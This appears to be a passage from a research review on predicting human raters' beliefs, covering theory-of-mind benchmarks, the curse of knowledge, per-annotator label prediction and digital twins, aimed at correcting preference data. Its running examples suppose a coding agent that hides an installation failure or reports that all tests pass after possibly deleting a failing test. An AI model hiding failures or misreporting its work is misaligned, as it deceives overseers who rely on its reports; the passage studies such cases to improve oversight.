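Sally's story is so common in training data that a model could answer from memory, so recent studies use new stories or formats. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download. In each of 192 short passages, one character moved something that belonged to another, such as a book from a box to a basket, while the owner was either present or absent. Each passage ended mid-sentence, as in "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "box" and "basket". Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 82.7%.

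These were fairly small models of an older generation, and they had to complete the sentence without reasoning first. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, so the scores are weak evidence about today's largest models. The effect of wording may hold up better in newer models. Both people and models attributed false beliefs more readily when the passage ended with what John "thinks" than when it ended with where he "looks". A predictor may therefore attribute mistaken beliefs to the rater more often when asked what the rater thought had happened than when asked what the rater would expect to find, so both wordings are worth trying.

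Getachew and Saparov use a program to generate stories, to avoid ones that models have memorized. Characters move between rooms and notice only what happens in the room they are in. GPT-4 and R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, both scored 100% on the original Sally story, but on random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on questions from the generator.

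A harder version uses stories of 100 events and asks what one character thinks a second character believes about where a third one is. GPT-5.4 scored only 9 points higher than GPT-4 on this version. Every model did much better when asked a factual question with the same answer, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. Predicting a rater's belief usually takes one step less, because it doesn't involve what the rater thought someone else believed. But the comparison suggests that a developer who knows which lines the rater saw should first ask the model what those lines report, and then what the rater would conclude from them.

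Models also do better when they can reason before answering. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a game where they had to act on other players' beliefs. In one scenario, a teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and an opponent then swaps the apple for a ball. The teammate will have to say what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns a point. The model can give up half a point to tell the teammate about the ball. It should do so here, but not if the teammate saw the swap. When models had to choose immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched people at tracking other players' beliefs. When they could reason first, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

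Ackerman then varied the scenarios to find out what made them hard. When models had to choose immediately, adding events that changed nobody's beliefs had little effect on accuracy, but adding changes of belief lowered it. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, accuracy at telling a teammate's true beliefs from false ones rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. This is fairly encouraging for agent logs, because length alone may not make predictions inaccurate, and a developer can list what the rater had seen by each point. Cutting irrelevant events is still sensible, since they sometimes caused errors in models that reasoned first.

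A rater's belief can also change partway through a log. They might conclude from the first half that an installation worked, then reach an error message. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested six models on 5,794 multiple-choice questions about generated conversations, many of them about a speaker who changes their mind at a planned point. In one conversation, a customer assumes a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models were good at identifying a speaker's current belief but much worse at recalling the earlier one. Overall accuracy ranged from 35.7% to 63.3%; guessing would score 25%.

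The six models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are well behind current ones, so this may no longer be a limit. Even if it is, the developer can easily guard against it by leaving anything the rater learned after choosing out of the predictor's input, since the label depends on what the rater believed at the moment of choosing.

### Measuring the curse of knowledge

Adults pass the Sally test easily, but their own knowledge still affects their answers in more sensitive tests. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes how Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) measured it with a story about a girl named Vicki. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and someone moves the violin. One group of participants learns that it is now in the red container, while another learns only that it is in a different container. All participants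 then estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each of four containers.

Vicki believes the same thing in both versions, so any difference between the groups comes from what the participants know. Those who knew about the red container rated Vicki 11 percentage points more likely to look there. The containers also change places in the story, and Birch and Bloom found a further 15-point effect when the red one ended up where the blue one had been, which gives Vicki a plausible reason to look in it.

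Later work suggests that the curse of knowledge is real but that plausibility affects it less than the original study found. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven large experiments and estimated the effect of plausibility at less than half the original figure. The original study would have had less than a 33% chance of detecting an effect that small. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found the curse of knowledge reliably across three experiments with 1,308 people in total.

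Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave language models the violin task in a study for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 put almost 100% on the blue container and nothing on the red one, whether or not the story revealed where the violin was, so it showed no curse of knowledge. GPT-4o-mini put only 12–35% on blue and spread the rest across the other containers, as if asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o put about 77% on blue when the story named the new location and 43% when it didn't, which is the opposite of the human bias.

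The violin story is only a few sentences long and has one hidden fact. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses a setting closer to labeling. The model receives a record of a scene and notes on what one character can perceive, and has to speak as that character. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model's character doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said.

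Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, such as a different object in a different place. Zhang subtracted the share of replies that mentioned the twin's fact from the share that mentioned the scene's own, so that lucky guesses would cancel out. A score of 100 means every reply leaked the hidden fact, and a score near zero means the replies mentioned it no more often than guessing would produce. The last column of the table shows how the score for unheard speech changed when Zhang rearranged the prompt and reworded the question.

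| Model | Speech in an unknown language | Speech out of earshot | Out of earshot, before and after the format change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 | 0, 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 | under 1, 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 | 78 | 6, 67 |
| Average of 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 | 64, 97 |

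Several of the strongest models kept the hidden facts out of their answers almost completely, even at the lowest reasoning setting available. More reasoning can help. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak for unknown languages fell from 26 points to 3 when Zhang raised the reasoning setting. For other models, the format mattered a great deal. The leak in Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. A developer can't rely on a published score and has to test the predictor in the format it will use.

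The twin design works for belief predictors too, and it needs no human data. Take two episodes that give the rater the same observation o but differ in their hidden facts, h₁ and h₂. The predicted probability of any belief b should be equal for both, so the leak is

Leak = P(b | o, h₁) − P(b | o, h₂)

The hidden failure and the early stop in the CUDA example are such a pair. If a predictor with the full log estimates a 60% chance that the rater suspected a hidden failure in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, the whole 40-point difference comes from facts the rater never saw.

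### Withholding the hidden facts

Telling a model to ignore what the character can't perceive helps only partly. When Zhang added a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand, the open-weight averages fell by about 20 points, from 82 and 87. Asking the model to list what the character perceives before answering cut the leak by about 65%. This worked well for models that wrote accurate lists, but other models included the hidden facts in theirs.

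Keeping the hidden facts out of the input worked much better. Zhang tested models on a second set of scenes with four kinds of hidden content: unheard speech, foreign speech, unseen actions and private messages. The open-weight models leaked 60.7 points on average when they received everything, and zero when they received only what the character could observe. They used permitted information equally often in both cases.

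In principle, a belief predictor loses nothing this way. Hidden facts can influence a rater only through what the rater sees, so once the predictor has the observation and the rater's record, the hidden facts add no information:

P(b | o, h, rater) = P(b | o, rater)

The equation assumes that the developer's record of what the rater observed is complete. If the rater watched the log appear live and noticed a long pause while the installation was failing, but the record omits the pause, then the hidden failure helps predict the rater's suspicion. Recording the pause is the better solution. Records of what raters read are also approximate. People skip much of the text in front of them, so opening a file is weak evidence of having read it.

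A developer can also withhold too much. Zhang replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could still notice, such as someone putting an unidentified object away. Characters mentioned the noticeable part in 100% of replies with these replacements, but in only 32% when Zhang deleted the events entirely. For an agent log, the predictor should therefore receive any timestamp gap or note about omitted lines that the rater could see, since these can make a rater suspicious.

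Without the hidden facts, the predictor also has to allow for events it cannot see. Ackerman's game tests a version of this problem when the model's own character leaves the room while others stay. The contents of a container may change during that absence, so the model should ask a teammate about them. Models that had to act immediately chose correctly about 53% of the time, close to chance, but several recent models matched people when they could reason first. A predictor with the same weakness might assume that a log showing no problems is complete, and so fail to predict that a rater would be suspicious.

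### When there is nothing to withhold

Withholding information from the model doesn't help if the rater saw the whole episode and misunderstood it, as many of Wen and colleagues' raters did. A model that recognized every wrong answer and assumed the raters had too would be wrong about what they believed each time they approved one. The wrong answer has to stay in the model's input because it is what the rater judged.

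Zhang could handle foreign speech by replacing the words with a note that someone had spoken Japanese. This works because, in these scenes, a character either understands a language or doesn't, and the system records which. A programmer with ten minutes to review a long script will understand some parts, misread others and never reach the rest. The developer would have to know what the programmer missed in order to withhold it, but that is what the predictor is supposed to find out. A model can also make errors if it does the filtering. When Zhang asked Qwen3.8-27B to rewrite scenes from a character's point of view, it reduced Japanese speech to a note that someone had spoken Japanese even for characters who understood it. The equivalent mistake in labeling would be to treat a competent reviewer as if they had understood nothing.

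A developer might instead use a weaker model as a stand-in for a less skilled rater, expecting it to miss the same bugs. The violin experiment gives little support for this. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were weaker than GPT-5, but their mistakes didn't resemble people's. One ignored Vicki's belief, and the other did worse when it had less of the information that could bias it. A rater's record on episodes with planted defects would probably be better evidence of what that rater tends to miss.

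### Whether these tests measure the right thing

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. The benchmarks measure what the researchers call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. The researchers think developers should care more about functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to what others do. Psychologists can test prediction alone because people who predict someone's behavior generally use the prediction when they act, but models may not. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem as a gap between knowing and doing.

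The main evidence comes from rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays the same move 100 times in a row. A win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, so a player who always wins earns one point per round and a player who chooses at random earns about zero. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move with 96.8% accuracy, yet fell 0.97 points per round short of the best possible score. If it had acted on its own predictions, it would have fallen only about 0.05 short. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell only 0.07 points per round short, but its stated predictions were right just 64% of the time.

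The objection is much weaker when the goal is to correct preference data. A belief predictor doesn't have to act on its prediction, because a separate program puts the probability into a formula. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind can be enough when people only want insights from a model and will make the decisions themselves.

Newer models have also narrowed the gap. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. On tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well when acting as when answering questions about the same situations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower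 when it had to act.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of several models in two strategy games. In the first, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The second was rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the first game and more in the second.

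Playing a game well is still poor evidence that a model can predict the other player. When Sohail and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. A developer who chose a belief predictor by its results in games could easily choose a bad one.

The underlying worry that a model may reason inconsistently across questions does apply to belief predictors. Ten of Zhang's 11 smaller open-weight models could usually state that a character didn't understand the language being spoken. Even on the scenes where models got this right, they still leaked 68.4 points. A predictor might likewise report correctly which lines a rater saw, then base its probabilities on the whole log. Comparing its probabilities across twin episodes would reveal this inconsistency, which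 testing the two answers separately would miss.

### Predicting people instead of characters

Researchers who write a false-belief story decide what its characters believe, so Sally never forgets where she left the toy and Vicki never mixes up the containers. Because raters do forget things and mix them up, a predictor that assigns 100% to the sensible belief can score perfectly on a benchmark of these stories and still be overconfident about people.

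Yongsatianchot came closest to testing this by asking models to predict how average people would answer the violin question. GPT-5 could solve the problem perfectly but overestimated how well other people would do. It predicted that they would put 80–85% on the blue container, but they actually put 59–71% on it, depending on what they knew. In 46–62% of its written reasoning, GPT-5 cited research findings, such as that 80–90% of people choose the original container, but those studies typically used an easier task with two containers. Only 15–21% of the reasoning mentioned the correct explanation, that people's own knowledge would affect their estimates.

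Trott and colleagues also checked whether models and people found the same passages hard. The model that matched people best accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. Newer models may do better, but we can't tell from accuracy scores, because models and people can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different passages.

Both comparisons use group averages, which are easier to predict than one person's belief. If a predictor overestimates raters the way GPT-5 overestimated the people in the violin study, it will tend to predict that they noticed everything on the screen and drew the sensible conclusion. For the quiet CUDA log, it might then predict that every rater was moderately suspicious, including those who never considered that the agent could have hidden an error.

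## Predicting a known rater's labels from past labels

Without information about a rater, a model can only estimate what a typical person would conclude from the same log. If the developer has kept the rater's earlier labels, the model can also learn how this rater differs from others. Researchers have mostly tested this on annotators, people who label short texts, for example by rating how sarcastic a reply is. The models in these experiments predict labels rather than beliefs, but the results show roughly how much a model can learn about one person from a few dozen past judgments.

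### Ways to make a predictor specific to one rater

The simplest way to predict a rater's labels is to describe the rater in the prompt, for example by age, gender, nationality and education. Digital twins are language models given far more extensive data on one real person.

A developer can instead put some of the rater's past labels in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, so a new rater only has to label a few items before the model can use those labels to predict others.

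Developers who train their own model can give each rater a learned identifier. This is a list of numbers that training adjusts until it captures how the rater tends to label. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, use 64 numbers per annotator. Their model joins three lists of numbers and predicts the label from the result:

z = [h; u; m]

Here h represents the text, u the annotator and m the annotator's demographic details. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* warns that models of individual annotators have too little data to learn from when someone has labeled only a few items.

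Fine-tuning trains a model further on one rater's labels so that it answers as that rater would. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of add-on weights for each rater, which takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of raters. They also tried a single shared model that received the rater's ID, but its answers for different raters were much harder to tell apart.

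### Why demographic descriptions add little

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much a description of an annotator could in principle help predict their labels. They fitted a regression to ten sets of labels for traits such as toxicity, politeness and irony, predicting each label from the annotator's known characteristics and allowing each text its own average. These characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variation in labels, whereas similar information explained about 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted for president.

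Between 25% and 70% of the variation in labels came from neither the text nor the recorded characteristics. Some of this is probably carelessness, but some must be stable differences between people that a demographic form doesn't capture. Past labels could reveal those differences.

Hu and Collier also added the descriptions to prompts for six language models, including GPT-4. The gains were modest and inconsistent. On irony, GPT-4's predictions explained 3% of the variation without the description and 5% with it, but on one of the toxicity datasets the share fell from 56% to 53%. These models are old, but newer ones would still be limited by the information in the description.

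Years of programming experience would probably be more useful than age or nationality for predicting how a rater labels an agent's log. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the difference between raters' labels it explains.

### What a prompt with past labels contains

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) includes a prompt for predicting how one annotator would rate the match between pairs of questions, from −5 to 5. The prompt begins with the instructions and a line identifying him as a 26-year-old Chinese man studying for a master's degree. It then lists his past ratings, each with the short reason he wrote at the time. The table paraphrases four of them.

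| Pair of questions | Rating | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What new employees should know before their first day at Exact Sciences, or at Garmin | −1 | The companies are different |
| How to become a voracious reader, or what a voracious reader is | −3 | One asks how, the other asks what |
| Everyday heroes, or everyday life under Nazi rule | −5 | The topics are different |
| How to believe in myself more, or how to believe in myself | 3 | The second person might have no self-belief at all |

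The prompt ends with a new pair, and the model assigns a probability to each possible rating. This annotator gives −1 when two questions differ only in their subject, so a human reader could guess that he would give about −1 to a pair asking for the capitals of France and Spain.

Sorensen and Choi limited prompts to 3,000 tokens, which left room for between 16 and 35 past labels on average, depending on the dataset.

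### The LeWiDi-2025 contest

Sorensen and Choi built this system for the Learning With Disagreements contest, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. One of the two tasks was to predict, in four datasets, the label that a particular annotator had given a text.

| Dataset | Annotators | Example | Labels people gave |
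| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi" | 1, 3, 1, 2 |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 506 | "It's ok, wine has fixed everything" | Yes, yes, yes |
| Paraphrase, from −5 to 5 | 4 | "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" | −1, −3, 5, 4 |
| Inference: does the statement follow from the text, contradict it, or neither? | 4 | "yeah i can believe that", then "I agree with what you said." | Follows, neither, neither, follows |

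The scores measure error, so lower is better. For the two rating scales, the score is the average distance between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the length of the scale. For irony, it is the share of wrong predictions. For inference, each of the three possible labels counts separately as right or wrong, because annotators could choose more than one.

The next table compares three of the teams with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. Opt-ICL, Sorensen and Choi's system, won overall. DeMeVa came second and twinhter third.

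| Dataset | Most frequent label | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm | 0.239 | **0.156** | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Irony | 0.316 | **0.289** | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | **0.080** |
| Inference | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | **0.124** |

On sarcasm, the winning system was off by about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. On irony, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the baseline, which is a small gain for a system trained on more than 60,000 labels. No other team did significantly better than the baseline on irony. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made this dataset hard.

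The baseline's strength is unclear. Leonardelli and colleagues describe it as the most common label in the training data, applied to every item, but Nguyen and Dang (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, describe it as each annotator's own most common label. The second version would be harder to beat, because it already accounts for people who call nearly everything ironic.

The contest also has no measure of how consistently raters give the same label when they see an item again, so an error rate of 0.289 on irony could be close to the lowest achievable or far from it.

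### Written explanations that may reveal the label

In the paraphrase and inference datasets, annotators wrote a short reason for each label. Nguyen and Dang's twinhter, a small fine-tuned model, beat much larger language models on both datasets. Its input was the pair of texts followed by the annotator's own explanation for that pair.

An explanation written after the label can easily reveal it. A rater who writes that a statement paraphrases the text has almost certainly labeled it as following from the text. If twinhter received such explanations for the test items, it was partly extracting the labels from the explanations rather than predicting them.

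Neither Nguyen and Dang nor the organizers say outright whether it did. Nguyen and Dang describe only one input format, with no separate version for testing. The organizers say they withheld the test labels but don't mention the explanations.

The scores also suggest that twinhter had the test explanations. When an annotator chooses one inference label and a system predicts a different one, two of the three possible labels count as wrong. An error of 0.124 therefore means about 81% of twinhter's predictions were right, compared with about 60% for Opt-ICL. Chen and colleagues later fine-tuned a model for each annotator in the same dataset, without giving the models the test explanations, and reached 64% at best. They used different test items, but a gap this large would be surprising if twinhter had only past labels.

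Opt-ICL didn't have this advantage, because it was given explanations only for past items and had to produce both the rating and the explanation for a new one. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the explanations for past items helped. Adding them to GPT-4o's prompt cut its error by only 0.01 or 0.02, and with Llama 3.1 70B the inference error rose slightly.

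A belief predictor should be judged on the many labels that come without the rater's written account of the episode, because a developer who has an account can use it to estimate the rater's belief. This makes twinhter's scores a poor guide to how well a predictor works.

### What made the winning system work

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system one at a time. The system uses Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They first trained it on more than 40 other datasets in which people's answers vary, and then on each contest dataset.

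| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographic details | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Only one past label in the prompt | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No training on the contest dataset | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No added training at all | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

Removing the demographic details made almost no difference, except that predictions on irony got slightly worse. Cutting the past labels in the prompt to one made predictions significantly worse on all four datasets. On paraphrases the error nearly doubled, even though the prompt still contained the annotator's ID and the model had trained on that annotator's labels. The model evidently made better use of past labels when they were in the prompt than when it had only trained on them.

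The version with one past label is also a useful baseline because it uses the text and the dataset's usual response patterns but has very little information about the individual. On sarcasm, it achieves about two thirds of the full system's improvement over always predicting the most frequent label, so only about a third comes from the rest of the annotator's record. On irony and inference, the rest of the record accounts for more than half of the improvement. A developer testing a belief predictor should make the same comparison, because a predictor can easily beat a fixed answer by using only the log and nothing specific to the rater.

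With past labels in the prompt but no added training, the model did worse on irony than always giving the most frequent label. Results on the small datasets didn't show that training was needed, but each dataset has only 50 test items, so modest differences there mean little.

Demographic details helped other teams more. Leonardelli and colleagues report that nationality and ethnicity helped the McMaster team, which fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and smaller model. McMaster's scores were still well behind Opt-ICL's on sarcasm and paraphrases, so demographics may mainly help systems that don't have past labels in the prompt.

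Ignatev and colleagues gave existing models ten past labels per annotator, without any training. They selected either labels for items similar to the new one or labels that reflected how often the annotator used each label. With GPT-4o, both selection methods did nearly as well as Opt-ICL on irony and paraphrases. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the baseline on irony, which Ignatev and colleagues attribute to weak support for some of the nine languages.

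One paraphrase annotator gave 0 to most unrelated questions where the others gave negative numbers. The models copied this habit and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. Copying the habit helps predict labels, but the annotator had the same opinion of the questions as everyone else and only used the scale differently. Some of the accuracy in these experiments therefore comes from learning how annotators use the scale, which wouldn't help predict what they believed.

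The models also tended to predict that everyone would agree on texts that look straightforward. In one exchange, someone recalls when a rupee was made of silver and worth a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" Most annotators called the reply ironic, although it looks like a plain question. A belief predictor with this tendency might predict that every rater believed what a tidy log appeared to show.

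All the annotators in the test sets had also labeled training items, so the contest measured only how well a system predicts familiar annotators' labels on new texts. Sorensen and Choi's method could in principle predict a new annotator's labels if the prompt included some of that person's past labels, but the contest didn't test this. With existing preference data, unreliable rater identifiers may prevent a developer from collecting one person's past labels.

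### Learning how one annotator explains a label

Predicting the reason for a label comes closer to predicting a belief. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce both the labels and the reasons of the four annotators in each of the small datasets. They first checked whether annotators explain their labels in recognizable ways. Given one inference label and its explanation, with much of the text's content filtered out, a simple classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

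They then compared several ways of imitating an annotator. The most elaborate, which they call CAPO, starts from a model already fine-tuned on the annotator. It then learns to prefer that annotator's answer, z⁺, to another annotator's answer to the same item, z⁻, by minimizing

Loss = −log σ( β · ( r(z⁺) − r(z⁻) ) )

Here r measures how much more likely an answer has become since this stage of training began. The formula has the same form as the standard choice model for preferences, but the rejected answer is only less typical of the person, not worse. For the inference data, Chen and colleagues used pairs in which both annotators had chosen the same label, so the model had to learn from differences in their explanations.

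The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. For the last two columns, a second language model compared each generated answer with the four annotators' real answers to that item and picked the closest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Correct inference label | Matched to the right annotator, inference | Matched to the right annotator, paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
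| Annotator's ID only | 47.2% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 50 past examples in the prompt | 53.5% | 26.5% | 46.3% |
| 50 examples and a written profile | 54.5% | 28.2% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% | 56.0% |

Fine-tuning considerably improved predictions of inference labels. When Chen and colleagues gave much larger models the same prompts, the gap narrowed, but the larger models weren't consistently better at imitating individual raters.

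The results for inference explanations are less encouraging. When CAPO's explanations were classified in groups, the classifier gave the intended annotator an average probability of 87%. Individually, the explanations resembled the right person's answer only 33% of the time. A model can evidently learn how long someone's sentences are and how often they write "might" without learning what they thought about a particular text, which is what a belief predictor has to get right.

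In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, CAPO's explanation is close to the annotator's but identifies the wrong missing fact. The text is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane," and the statement adds that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows this. The annotator objected that the text doesn't specify what shows that history repeats itself. CAPO's explanation was that the text doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. Chen and colleagues count this as an improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, because it points to missing information, while the fine-tuned model's explanation was only that both sentences mention history repeating itself. In an agent log, the equivalent would be predicting correctly that a rater found something missing, but naming the restart when the rater was worried about the installation.

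Sarumi and colleagues report far higher scores on the inference data. Their earlier classifier scored 70.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels, and two versions that also write explanations scored 92.3 and 93.9. They credit the explanations for the improvement, but this is hard to accept on the evidence given. In the version that scored 93.9, they froze the classifier before training the part that writes explanations, so that training can't have improved it. The generated explanations were only moderately close in meaning to the real ones, scoring about 50 out of 100.

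### From labels to beliefs

Predicting labels in the inference dataset comes closest to what a belief predictor has to do, because the labels depend on what people think a text means and hardly at all on what they want. *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) gives the example of a king who, according to the text, built himself a palace "the next year". When raters label whether it follows that he built it in only one year, their labels reveal what they believe happened. People who think he finished it that year will say yes, and people who think he may only have started will say that the text doesn't settle it.

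Among contest-related results on this dataset that used no explanations, the lowest error was 0.22, from Llama 3.1 70B with ten past labels. That corresponds to roughly 67% of labels right, compared with 48% for always guessing the most frequent label. This suggests that past judgments can help predict beliefs of this kind, though the evidence comes from only four annotators and 50 short texts.

Even when the rater is known, a label may not show what the rater believed. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found annotators who chose different labels but gave very similar explanations. They had apparently understood the text in the same way but disagreed about which label fit it. Sarumi and colleagues point out that two annotators can also assign the same label for different reasons.

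Preference labels make this worse because raters with different beliefs and values can give the same label, as in the CUDA example. Suppose two raters compare two episodes. In one, a coding agent reports that all tests now pass but doesn't say whether it fixed the bug or deleted the failing test. In the other, the agent admits that a test still fails, and both raters value that episode at 0.

| | Trusting rater | Suspicious rater |
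| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the agent fixed the bug | 80% | 20% |
| Probability that it deleted the test | 20% | 80% |
| Value of fixing the bug | 5 | 5 |
| Value of deleting the test | −5 | 2.5 |
| Value of the report as it looks to the rater | 3 | 3 |

The suspicious rater thinks the test was obsolete and doesn't mind losing it. When β is 1, each rater has a 95% chance of preferring the report that all tests pass, so a model that has seen only comparisons like this one could easily attribute the trusting rater's beliefs to the suspicious rater.

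The mistake matters when the developer uses the belief to work out what the rater wants. Suppose the developer knows that a fix is worth 5 and assumes that the suspicious rater was 80% sure of a fix. Then the labels fit only if deletion is worth −5. The developer concludes that this rater strongly objects to deleting tests, when the rater mildly approves.

The two raters would usually label a comparison differently if it showed the deletion openly, and their past labels may already include such a comparison. The trusting rater would prefer an open deletion to an admitted failure less than 1% of the time, and the suspicious rater 92% of the time. Once the model has labels that show how each rater feels about deletions, it can use their labels on ambiguous reports as evidence of what they believed. The choice of past labels for the prompt may therefore matter more than their number.

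A more direct approach would be to put the rater's past beliefs in the prompt. Sorensen and Choi's format already has room for a reason beside each rating, and a developer who has given raters a questionnaire could put their answers there instead. The prompt would then contain what the rater was shown, what they believed and which episode they chose, and the model would predict their belief for a new episode. Nobody appears to have tried this on episodes from AI agents. Length would be a problem, since 30 past judgments fit into 3,000 tokens only when each item is a sentence or two, and one agent log can be longer than that whole prompt, so the developer would have to cut each past episode down to the lines the rater relied on.

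## Predicting a person's answers from interviews, surveys or profiles

A developer who has few past labels from a rater could instead interview the rater or give them a long survey, and use the answers to build a digital twin. So far researchers have used digital twins mostly to predict attitudes and choices rather than beliefs about what happened in an episode, but their studies are the largest tests of whether a model can learn what sets one person apart from another.

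### Building a twin

Most digital twins are made without further training the model. The developer puts everything known about the person into the prompt and asks the model to answer a new question as that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour spoken interviews. An AI interviewer asked about their life stories and views on current issues, and followed up on their answers. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and the model received the person's whole transcript each time it answered a question.

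For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) paid 2,058 Americans $37 each to answer 500 survey questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, which took 2.4 hours on average. The survey also included well-known experiments on judgment and a study of what people would buy at various prices. The researchers left the answers to the experiments and the purchasing study out of the prompt and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them.

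Both teams later asked people the same questions again to estimate the test-retest ceiling.

### Scores as a share of the ceiling

Park and colleagues tested their twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that mostly covers attitudes and behavior. The twins matched the real person's answers 68.85% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85. A later version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* revises this to 0.83 for twins built from interviews, and reports 0.82 for those built from surveys and 0.86 for those built from both. Twins given only demographic details scored 0.74, so two hours of interview added 9 points. Shorter interviews may provide much of that gain, since in the first version the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.79 when the researchers deleted a random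 80% of each transcript.

Twin-2K-500 gives partial credit for near misses:

Accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − real answer| / range of the scale

Toubia and colleagues report that their digital twins averaged 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the 81.7% that people averaged when they answered the same questions again. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so on a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 83%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of people's retest score. The twins covered a little over half the distance between random guessing and the retest score.

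A predictor can do better than random guessing on this measure without any information about the people answering. If their answers are spread evenly over a scale, always choosing the midpoint scores 75%.

### Correlation across questions and across people

Correlation can also make a predictor look better than it is, depending on what the researcher correlates. Suppose three raters read the quiet CUDA log and say how likely each of three events seemed, and a belief predictor estimates their answers. Each cell in the table gives the rater's answer followed by the prediction, in percent.

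| Event | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Correlation across raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drivers installed | 80, 90 | 90, 80 | 100, 90 | 0 |
| The agent hid a failure | 50, 40 | 30, 40 | 40, 50 | 0 |
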